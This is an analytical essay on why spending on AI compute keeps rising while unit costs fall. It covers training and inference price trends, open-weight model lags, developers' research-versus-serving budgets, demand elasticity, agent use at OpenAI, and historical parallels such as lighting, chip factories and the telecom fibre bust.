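GPT-2 has the longest record of public attempts to repeat a result cheaply. OpenAI trained it in 2019 for about $43,000, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy beat GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests for about $73, using eight H100s for about three hours, according to a note that Willison (2026) reproduced. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year.

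The fall is large but much slower than the formula predicts. At a combined rate of a factor of 4.47 a year, repeating GPT-2 would now cost $1.20. The slower fall is consistent with the finding that small runs gain less from new methods, and hardware accounts for a larger share of it than the formula predicts. Gundlach broke down an earlier stage of the fall, from $43,000–50,000 in 2019 to $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 10 and the use of fewer calculations for about 3. The remaining factor of a little over 2 probably comes from newer software that keeps the chips busier. He warns that some of these inputs could be off by a factor of four.

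The cost of matching GPT-4 fell at about the predicted pace, but the cost of matching GPT-2 did not. GPT-4 is closer to the capability that companies pay for today, but in its case copying from other models may have helped reduce the cost.

### Waiting for an open-weight model

A buyer can often avoid the cost of training altogether by waiting for someone to publish a model of the required ability. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as those from DeepSeek. Estimates of the wait vary with the test:

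- Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average on Epoch AI's general index of capability, Epoch AI found in May. An earlier measurement by Epoch AI gave three months.
- In cyber capabilities the gap is longer. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An October finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven.
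- *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the longer figure may be closer to what a buyer would notice.

Most buyers who can accept the best model from a year ago can therefore get a similar one and pay only to run it, not to train it.

These models are not getting cheaper to produce, however. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). That is almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4 and four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. A developer that wants to stay four months behind the leaders has to keep increasing the size of its own training runs as the leaders advance.

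### The price of using a model

For most buyers, the price of running a model matters more than the cost of training one. The most careful study of how that price changes is *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). They collected old versions of the price-comparison site Artificial Analysis from April 2024 to October 2025 and took the lowest price per token that any supplier charged for each model. They multiplied that price by the number of tokens the model used in Epoch AI's tests to get the cost of running it on a whole test. The total matters because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more if it writes many more tokens before it answers.

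The researchers fitted this equation for each test:

log(price) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) − c × time in years

The middle term adjusts for the higher price of better models, on the assumption that each extra point is harder to gain near 100%. The last term gives the fall in price at a constant score, a factor of eᶜ a year. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer who considered only those two things would ignore the rest.

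| Test | Yearly fall in price (factor) | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6 |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | – |

The software result is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall. The falls are smaller, at 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6, when every model is counted instead of only the best value.

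The open-weight column helps separate technical progress from competition. Any cloud company can offer these models, so their prices should stay fairly close to the cost of running them. The researchers divided the fall in these prices by the improvement in hardware and got a factor of about 3 a year, close to the best-known rate for pre-training. In the maths test, prices fell faster for all models, which suggests that shrinking profit margins also played a part. Margins cannot shrink forever, and the data ends just before hardware rents began to rise, so prices may have fallen more slowly since.

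Prices also fall at very different rates depending on the test and the score. On the science questions, the price of the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price of the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a wider spread, from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower numbers to counting the whole bill instead of the price per token, starting a year later and including far more models. A level of performance tends to get cheaper fastest when it has only just become possible, probably because the first model to reach it is inefficient and has few competitors.

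Part of the fall in running costs comes from spending more on training. A developer can train a small model for longer until it matches a larger one, then run it for less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. That is worthwhile for a model with millions of users.

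### Why the best model can get more expensive

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated what several new models cost per test, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026):

| Model | Average cost per test | Score on the firm's index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.03 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.86 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.86 | At least 59 |
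| Claude Fable 5 | $3.15 | At least 59 |

Fable 5 cost about 100 times as much as V4-Flash for a lead of roughly ten points. Yet V4-Flash was close to the recent frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored about 51 on the same index by early March, according to data in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Within five months, V4-Flash offered almost the same score for three cents a test. Lee Kai-fu, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, gives a less extreme rough estimate that DeepSeek's models trail the American leaders by about 10% and cost 5–10% as much, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*.

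A given score gets cheaper over time, but the price of the best model doesn't necessarily fall, because its score keeps rising and higher scores take larger models and longer reasoning. In *The Price of Progress*, the average bill for running the software test stayed about the same while the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 4.7, so the move to better models must have roughly offset that fall. The bill for the science test went up.

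Suppose the best model costs $1 per task this year. Next year, a model of the same ability might cost 10–20 cents per task, and the new best model, which reasons for longer, might cost $3. A buyer who always wants the best model would then pay three times as much per task, while a buyer content with this year's level would pay 80–90% less, possibly to the same supplier.

The argument that compute purchases shrink therefore holds for buyers who need only a fixed capability. If prices keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a company that spends $100 million this year on a fixed amount of work at today's capability level would pay $10–20 million next year and $1–4 million the year after. At the slowest rate in the science test, it would pay $59 million and then $35 million. Such a company would soon not need most of the computing in a five-year reservation.

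## Why has total spending risen while unit costs fell?

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices explain little of this growth, because in the best available estimates, total spending on AI stays about the same when the price of using it falls. Most of the increase seems to come from competition between developers and from new uses for AI, including AI research.

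### Where the compute goes

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates from the company's prospectus that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the total, down from 44% a year earlier. Total spending grew 3.8-fold over that year, and training, research and internal use accounted for about 70% of the increase.

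Other developers also spend more on research than on serving customers. The table combines the Anthropic figures with Epoch AI's breakdown for OpenAI and Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93bn | At most $3.02bn | At least 66% |
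| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142M | $38M | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183M | $9M | 95% |

The 2026 figure for serving users includes up to $640 million for free access to Claude. The OpenAI row is less certain than the others because it relies on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. Press reports put research compute at $1 billion after OpenAI had spread the cost over several years, and Epoch AI doubled this, assuming that "several" meant two. The Anthropic figures for 2025 also come from press reports and add up to $6.8 billion, close to the $7.3 billion in a draft of the prospectus.

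These splits limit how much a compute contract could shrink if training became cheaper. OpenAI's final training runs cost about $480 million in 2024, and if they had been free, its compute bill would have fallen by 7%. Better methods also make experiments cheaper, but even if Anthropic halved the cost of all its research compute and did no extra research, its total bill would fall by only about a third.

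OpenAI found a cheaper way to train, but its research compute budget still nearly doubled in 2025, the year it released GPT-5.

### What a better model costs

Developers can roughly predict how much a language model will improve if they train it with more compute. They usually measure improvement by loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word in a text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this formula, a type of equation known as a scaling law:

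loss = 1.7 + 1,070 ÷ C^0.155

C is the training compute in FLOP. More compute cannot remove the 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss, the reducible part, falls by 30% each time compute rises tenfold. Since 30% of a smaller number is a smaller step, equal steps need larger and larger multiples of compute:

| Reducible loss | Compute needed (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above | Cost at Grok 4's cost per calculation |
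|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | – | $1M |
| 0.15 | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 | $7M |
| 0.10 | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 14 | $99M |
| 0.05 | 8.7 × 10²⁷ | 88 | $8.7bn |

The first step costs an extra $6 million and the last an extra $8.6 billion, for the same reduction in loss.

Falling costs allow progress on a fixed budget, but a growing budget buys the same progress sooner. The usual estimates imply that chips and methods together cut the cost of a given result by a factor of 4.47 a year. At that rate, a developer with $99 million could afford the $8.7 billion run in the last row after about three years. If it also raised its budget by a factor of 3.5 a year, the current trend for frontier runs, it could afford that run in 1.6 years.

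The exact multiples are uncertain. An older scaling law, which Gundlach and colleagues also cite, has an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155. By that law, halving the reducible loss would take about 190,000 times as much compute, rather than about 90 times. Neither law covers post-training, which has recently been a cheaper source of improvement.

One could also read the table as a reason to stop scaling up. A scaling law estimates how much compute an improvement takes, but not how valuable the improvement is, and on many tests the gains are becoming very small. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. On that curve, models reach 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and then level off near 95%. At the top of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds only 1–2 points.

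Whether a small gain in accuracy is worth buying depends on the work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who use AI. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so she has little left to gain once the AI is right 99% of the time. The other gives the AI the longest tasks it can finish alone, so he benefits from every reduction in the error rate. If an AI makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises that to 138 steps. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, which may be worth paying for if customers place enough value on tasks twice as long.

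### The cost of falling behind

Suppose that three developers each spend $1 billion a year on research compute, and that costs fall at the same rate as before. One banks all its savings, one keeps its budget constant, and one raises its budget by a factor of 3.5 a year. Two years later, they are far apart:

| Strategy | Yearly spending | Compute, adjusted for better methods (start = 1) | Reducible loss |
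|---|---|---|---|
| Bank the savings | $50M | 1 | Unchanged |
| Keep the budget | $1bn | 20 | 37% lower |
| Raise the budget | $12bn | 245 | 57% lower |

A developer that kept its savings instead of training a better model would have the same model as before at a twentieth of the cost. That would be a good business if customers kept paying the old price, but they probably would not. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A developer that stopped improving its model would soon be competing with models that people can run at home.

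Customers move quickly to new models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from many companies. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none had been available in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

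This effect may have slowed Anthropic's growth in 2026. Its revenue grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters and then by 47%, to $16.96 billion, in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several versions of Claude Opus and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, so the quarter is only weak evidence that a worse model reduces sales.

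Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its success depends on continuing to develop the most capable models, which it may be unable to do without enough compute, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This warning matches how Anthropic behaves, though companies list every plausible risk in such documents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that developers must slow the improvement of AI, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) recounts. The company still kept adding to its compute contracts that autumn. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Developers might all prefer to spend less together, but any developer that does so alone loses customers.

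A developer can readily find another use for spare compute. On 7 August, for example, OpenAI limited where researchers could run its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the training work it analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. However, OpenAI had already secured those chips, so leaving them idle would have saved little, and their reuse doesn't show that the company would have bought them again.

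Competition can also make an individual training run smaller, as it did when OpenAI hurried to release GPT-5. Rivalry makes developers reluctant to cut their budgets first, but they still need revenue or investment to fund those budgets. If followers can match each new model within a year, the leader has at most a year to earn back its research costs from customers who will pay extra for the best model.

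### When a lower price raises the bill

Customers may respond to lower prices by using so much more AI that they spend more in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. It depends on the price elasticity of demand, written here as e. If e is constant, and k is a number that reflects the overall level of demand, then:

quantity = k × price^(−e)

spending = price × quantity = k × price^(1 − e)

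When e is less than one, the exponent in the second equation is positive, so spending falls as the price falls. When e is more than one, the exponent is negative and spending rises. When e is exactly one, spending stays the same because the extra use offsets the lower price.

| Elasticity | Spending after the price halves | Spending after the price falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Down 27% | Down 65% |
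| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.11 | Up 8% | Up 29% |
| 2 | Doubles | Rises tenfold |

The same condition applies when better methods reduce the compute needed for each task. If a task takes half as much compute and the supplier halves the price of the task, its total compute use rises only if customers order more than twice as many tasks.

Demirer and colleagues estimated two of the elasticities in the table, 0.55 and 1.11, by measuring how the number of tokens customers bought on OpenRouter varied with the price. They used 32,539 daily observations of open-weight models. Several cloud companies often sell the same open-weight model at different prices, so the researchers could separate the effect of price from that of quality.

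A simple comparison across models gave an elasticity of 0.55. This is probably too low, because better models cost more and attract more customers, which hides some of the effect of price. Comparing prices for the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. The researchers' preferred estimate compares suppliers of the same model on the same day and allows for lasting differences between suppliers. It was 1.11, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

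Even the estimate of 1.11 probably overstates how much total demand responds to price. When one supplier cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other suppliers of the same model, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper suppliers automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to hold for the whole market in the short run.

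Other evidence from OpenRouter suggests that price has a limited effect on use. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi ran a separate regression and found an elasticity of almost exactly one, but prices explained only 18% of the variation in use within a given model. Tunguz (2025) notes that open models cost 10 to 100 times less than proprietary ones, but their market share had held fairly steady at 22–25%, apart from a brief mid-year rise.

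The response to lower prices could be much larger over several years. A company may need months to redesign its work around AI, and a study of daily prices would miss that. Demirer and colleagues accept that falling prices could raise total spending over a longer period.

Sales figures alone cannot show why spending rose, because other things change along with price. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that at the software company Vercel, the average price per token fell by 13.6% in July while use rose by 59% and spending by 37%. If the lower price had caused all the extra use, the elasticity would be about 3.2. But AI use was growing quickly anyway, and the available models were improving.

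Some buyers also spend their savings on better models instead of more tokens. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed fairly stable in 2025 because they kept moving to more capable models.

By a rough calculation, lower prices explain only a small part of the growth in spending. If the elasticity of demand for chips were also 1.11, a 49% yearly improvement in computing per dollar would raise spending by about 4% a year, but spending on AI chips is rising by about 70% a year.

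Purchases also kept growing in 2026, when chip rents rose. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute", and that it buys short-term capacity, usually at a higher price per unit, when its long-term contracts fall short. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company used about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, which would be about half of its compute spending for that period. Customers evidently wanted more AI at any given price than they had a year earlier.

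### Agents and automated research

Much of the new demand comes from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A person asking a chatbot questions can read only so much text in a day, which limits how much compute they use, but the same person can leave several agents running overnight.

OpenAI's researchers are an extreme example. The table shows how much AI they used per day, valued at OpenAI's customer prices. The figures come from both editions of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, with the March figure from Tunguz and the September figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

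| 2026 | Median researcher | Researcher at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | – |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The median rose about 170-fold in seven months. In October, each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once during busy periods.

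Other departments are also using AI more. According to OpenAI, the amount of text the median user generated with AI rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026.

These figures don't show what a paying customer would spend. OpenAI's researchers don't pay the bill, and running the models costs OpenAI less than its list prices. The company also sells agents, so it benefits from showing heavy use. Still, its researchers do seem to value the agents. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* includes a survey that asked researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

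Agents still use a small part of OpenAI's compute. The October figures imply that they use at least $1.2 billion of compute a year at list prices for every thousand researchers, counting only the top tenth of researchers at $23,000 a day each and the next four-tenths at $2,400. That is about 2% of the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend this year. If use grew tenfold again, it would be a large expense even at OpenAI's own costs.

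The larger effect on purchases may come from the experiments that agents make possible. An agent that writes code faster lets a researcher test more ideas, and each test needs chips. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, although the company also had much more compute available. OpenAI expects compute to limit research more as other bottlenecks ease.

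*AI 2027's Compute Forecast* projects a similar pattern at a leading developer that has automated much of its research. Running the AI researchers would take only 5–10% of the developer's compute, while their experiments would take 35% and generating training data another 20%. Automating research need not reduce the research budget, because a company that replaced expensive staff with cheap agents could still need more chips for the agents' experiments.

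Agents could also reduce the need for compute by finding more efficient methods. That would lower a developer's spending only if it didn't reinvest the savings, and so far developers have reinvested them. Progress may also be slower than the growth in agent use suggests. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, but OpenAI warns that part of the increase may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Some researchers complained that agents lacked judgement and produced poor work that people had to check closely. If the extra use does not produce better models, OpenAI would have a reason to ration it.

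### Could followers become nearly as good?

The strongest argument against continued growth in spending is that leading developers may eventually get too little for their money. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach et al.) compares a leading developer with a "meek" one that never increases its budget. Both start with $1,000 and benefit equally from better methods (a factor of 2.8 a year) and better chips (1.4 a year), which together multiply what each dollar buys by 3.92 a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year, so its compute, adjusted for better methods, grows by a factor of 14 a year.

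After t years, the difference in their loss is:

gap = A × (3.92^t × C)^(−0.155) − A × (14^t × C)^(−0.155)

A is 1,070, from the scaling law, and C is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The gap grows at first because the leader moves down the curve faster. It later shrinks because the leader reaches the flat part of the curve while the follower is still catching up. With these numbers, the gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten, when the leader is spending about $340 million a year. Under the older scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.057, the gap peaks after nine or ten years.

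If the leader's budget stops growing, both developers keep improving through better chips and methods, and the gap still closes.

If real models behaved this way, a leader would eventually have little reason to raise its research budget. The evidence from 2025 was mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models priced at $0.50–1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even widen.

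The argument also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure that it applies when models learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, methods that developers now use on a large scale. Models trained this way might acquire skills beyond those in human writing, with no obvious limit.

Some of the same researchers have since narrowed the claim. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, leaders and followers always converge on a measure with a maximum, such as a test score out of 100. On a measure without a maximum, they converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, an extremely slow rate. The length of tasks that AI can complete seems to grow much faster, so leaders could keep their advantage on that measure. The researchers expect followers to catch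 up in some kinds of work but not in others.

The scaling formula leaves out another advantage followers have, which is that they can copy methods a leader had to run many experiments to find. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore devote a larger share of their research compute to final training runs. MiniMax did devote a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was not clearly different from OpenAI's. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, which would also have saved MiniMax some research.

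So far, though, many customers have paid for models from the leading companies. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter despite costing six times as much as open ones on average. OpenRouter covers just under 1% of the total market, and its customers may not be typical. Demirer and colleagues suggest that standard tests may miss differences in quality, or that buyers distrust open models because of privacy concerns, weaker brands or less customer support.

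A leading AI developer could protect its sales without training much larger models if buyers mainly pay for trust and support, but it has to keep improving its models if they pay for better performance. Demand for the very best performance is already limited on OpenRouter. In December 2025, 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on a capability index, while the best available model scored over 0.7. People used much weaker models for translation than for programming.

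Convergence would weaken the case for research spending, which is at least 60% of compute spending at every company in the table above. Companies would still need compute to serve customers, since even a cheap model needs many chips if it has many users.

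## Did spending shrink in other industries when unit costs fell?

In most earlier technologies whose unit costs collapsed, spending rose for years or decades before it levelled off. In chipmaking, the cost of a leading factory is still rising. The main exception is telecommunications, where American companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay optical fibre. Customers needed only a small part of it, and investment fell by about 60% in two years.

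| Case | Unit cost | Total spending | Largest single purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Transistor cost fell 20–30% a year for decades | Rose over the long run | Leading factory: about $4M around 1970, $10–20bn or more now |
| Supercomputers | Cost per calculation fell over 100-million-fold, 1976–2024 | No consistent series | Top machine: from about $8M to $600M |
| Light in Britain | Fell about 3,000-fold, 1800–2000 | Rose 18-fold by 1900, then levelled off | Mostly small purchases |
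| DNA sequencing | One genome: about $95M in 2001, $500 in 2022 | Rose, then levelled off | Fell after the first genome |
| US telecommunications | Capacity prices fell over 90% in two to three years | $47bn in 1995, $121bn in 2000, $49bn in 2002 | No consistent series |

Five famous cases can help us work out why spending kept rising in one industry and collapsed in another. We can't use them to estimate how likely AI spending is to shrink, partly because people remember the technologies that became widespread.

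### Jevons and coal

The argument that efficiency raises consumption goes back to the British economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect better steam engines to save coal, in a passage that Fouquet and Pearson quote in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012). A more efficient engine makes steam power cheaper, and he expected businesses to use so much more of it that coal consumption would rise. In AI, compute corresponds to coal, and a better algorithm corresponds to a better engine.

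Economists call the lost part of the expected saving the rebound. A rebound of 20% leaves four-fifths of the saving, while one above 100% means consumption rises, as Jevons predicted. Recent studies of energy use have mostly found rebounds below 100%. For lighting, Fouquet and Pearson cite a review that put the household rebound at 5–20%, but also a study of poor rural households in India that found 50–200%. The Indian households probably had far more unmet need for light.

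### Light

Lighting has one of the longest records. Fouquet and Pearson combined fuel prices, fuel use and lamp efficiency to estimate what people in Britain paid for light itself, measured in lumen-hours. Multiplying their prices by their quantities gives spending, in pounds of the year 2000:

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Spending per person | Share of income | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
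| 1800 | £8,000 | £9 | 0.5% | £0.14bn |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £34 | 2.3% | £0.9bn |
| 1900 | £250 | £64 | 2.0% | £2.6bn |
| 1950 | £18 | £56 | 1.0% | £2.8bn |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £33 | 0.2% | £1.9bn |

In the nineteenth century, the price fell 32-fold and total spending rose 18-fold. In the twentieth, the price fell another 100-fold, but total spending ended about a quarter lower than it began.

The difference lies in what people could still do with more light. Gas lamps, and later kerosene lamps for poorer households, let people work, study and socialise after dark. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the price elasticity of demand was about 1.2 in the early nineteenth century, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s and fell below one around 1900. The response to income changed even more. In the 1890s, a 10% rise in income raised the use of light by about 35%, compared with about 3% a century later. *Lessons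 from energy history for climate policy* (Fouquet, 2016) finds a similar rise and fall in the response to income for British energy services in general.

The early estimates are shaky. Between 1750 and 1800 the price almost halved, but use per person fell slightly, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 1.2 even though incomes also fell. The turn around 1900 is more convincing because it is visible in the prices and quantities themselves.

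The price of lamp fuel captures only part of the fall in the price of light, because lamps also became far more efficient. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* (Nordhaus, 1996) found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. The price of a chip-hour can mislead in the same way, since most buyers of AI want a finished task.

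AI for routine tasks could follow the path of lighting much faster. In 2024 and 2025, the price of AI of a fixed ability fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, it becomes 32 times cheaper in about two years, a drop that took a century for light. Buyers may not find new uses that quickly. The comparison is weaker for the best models because many AI buyers keep moving to models that can do more, whereas a lumen-hour was the same product in 2000 as in 1800, and a person can use only so much of it.

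### Chip factories

The cost of making a transistor, the basic switch in a chip, fell by 20–30% a year for decades, according to Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020). The calculation is:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon × area of a transistor

At Intel, the first term rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014, but the second fell by 96%, so a transistor cost 89% less.

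Shrinking transistors made them cheaper but made chip factories more expensive, because smaller parts are harder to make. A chip factory cost about $4 million around 1970 and can now cost $10–20 billion or more, according to SemiWiki. That implies the cost doubled roughly every four and a half years, close to the four-year doubling in Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after Intel board member Arthur Rock.

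The semiconductor industry grew along with its factories, because cheaper transistors made it worthwhile to put electronics into more products. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports that value added in US semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.04% of GDP in 1958 to 0.77% in 1997. The trade group SEMI expects spending to keep rising, with chipmakers spending $133 billion on equipment for plants using the standard wafer size in 2026 and $151 billion in 2027, Quartz (2026) reports.

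Factories kept getting more expensive even when unit costs fell more slowly. In the price indexes that Flamm compares, memory chip prices fell 27–38% a year from 2005 to 2011. Over the next five years, the yearly change ranged from a 14% fall to a 2% rise, depending on the index. Yet the price of a leading factory, which Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production* puts at $3–4 billion for 2003–2005, has since risen to its present level. Some customers did hold back when a new generation of manufacturing technology didn't make transistors cheaper. Nvidia and AMD skipped it and waited five years for the next one.

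AI computing resembles this case because each leading facility costs more than the last, even though each calculation costs less. Few companies can pay for such facilities. Most chip companies stopped making their own chips and turned to specialist manufacturers such as TSMC, which pool orders from many customers. In AI, two companies account for 89% of the value of compute contracts.

TSMC and AI developers finance their purchases differently, though. TSMC typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on factories and equipment, according to the Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025), so its purchases have grown roughly in step with its sales. AI developers have signed contracts that depend on future sales.

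### Supercomputers and genomes

The price of the top supercomputer has risen much more slowly than its speed. The Cray-1 of 1976 cost about $8 million and could perform 160 million operations a second. El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began using in 2024, cost about $600 million and performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. El Capitan is about ten billion times as fast as the Cray-1 and cost 75 times as much, or roughly 14 times as much after inflation. Frontier, the previous fastest supercomputer, also cost about $600 million.

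Governments buy most of these supercomputers, and research budgets limit what they can pay. AI companies do not have this limit. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about 60 times as much as El Capitan, and its owners expect to earn the money back from customers.

In DNA sequencing, the largest purchase shrank while the market grew. The Human Genome Project, which produced the first human genome sequence, cost about $2.7 billion, including much work besides sequencing. UK Biobank, a health database, later had about half a million people's genomes sequenced for about £200 million. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of sequencing one genome fell from about $9 million in mid-2007 to about $500 in 2022.

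Revenue at Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, rose from $367 million in 2007 to $4.5 billion in 2021, as doctors and researchers found new uses such as prenatal tests and cancer research. It was slightly lower in 2024. One company's sales are only a rough guide to the market, since competitors also grew. But demand for personal genome sequencing is limited because most people need it only once. Demand from an AI buyer with a fixed list of tasks is similarly limited.

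### The telecommunications bust

Investment by publicly traded US telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. US fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000.

Builders had badly overestimated demand. Internet traffic roughly doubled each year, according to estimates, which multiplies it by 16 in four years. A popular claim held that it doubled every three to four months. Doubling every four months would multiply it by 4,096 over the same period.

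Better technology added to the surplus. In 1996, the best equipment could send 20 gigabits a second through a single fibre, and by 2000 it could send 400. Together with the longer routes, that would have raised potential capacity about 45-fold even if the number of fibres per route had stayed the same. By June 2001, only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Carriers objected that unlit fibre should not count as supply.

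Prices then fell much faster than use grew. A standard line between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year to lease in 2000 and less than $150,000 in early 2002, according to InternetNews' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*. Prices between major cities in the United States and Europe fell by about 70% a year for three years. The research firm TeleGeography found that lower prices had not boosted demand, which was growing by 74% a year worldwide, Light Reading reported. Combining the two rates gives a rough idea of what happened to spending:

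1.74 × 0.30 = 0.52

At those rates, customers' spending would have fallen by almost half each year, even though they used far more capacity. Long contracts would have slowed the fall.

Debt made the fall in prices worse. The industry's debt peaked at $306 billion in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Carriers that needed cash to pay lenders sold capacity below cost, as Beckert described in *Bandwidth price collapse* (2002). When a carrier went bankrupt, its network stayed in the market. A new owner might buy it for a tenth of the construction cost and could then undercut every rival that still had debts to pay. Newer networks also had lower unit costs, so late entrants could charge less than the companies that had built first.

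Some economists dispute that telecom carriers built too much. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that carriers owned from those they swapped or leased from each other, and finds excessive expansion only in the swaps and leases. Totals for AI contracts could similarly count the same capacity twice. Even if carriers didn't overbuild, investors still lost money because the capacity earned so little.

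### AI chips and fibre

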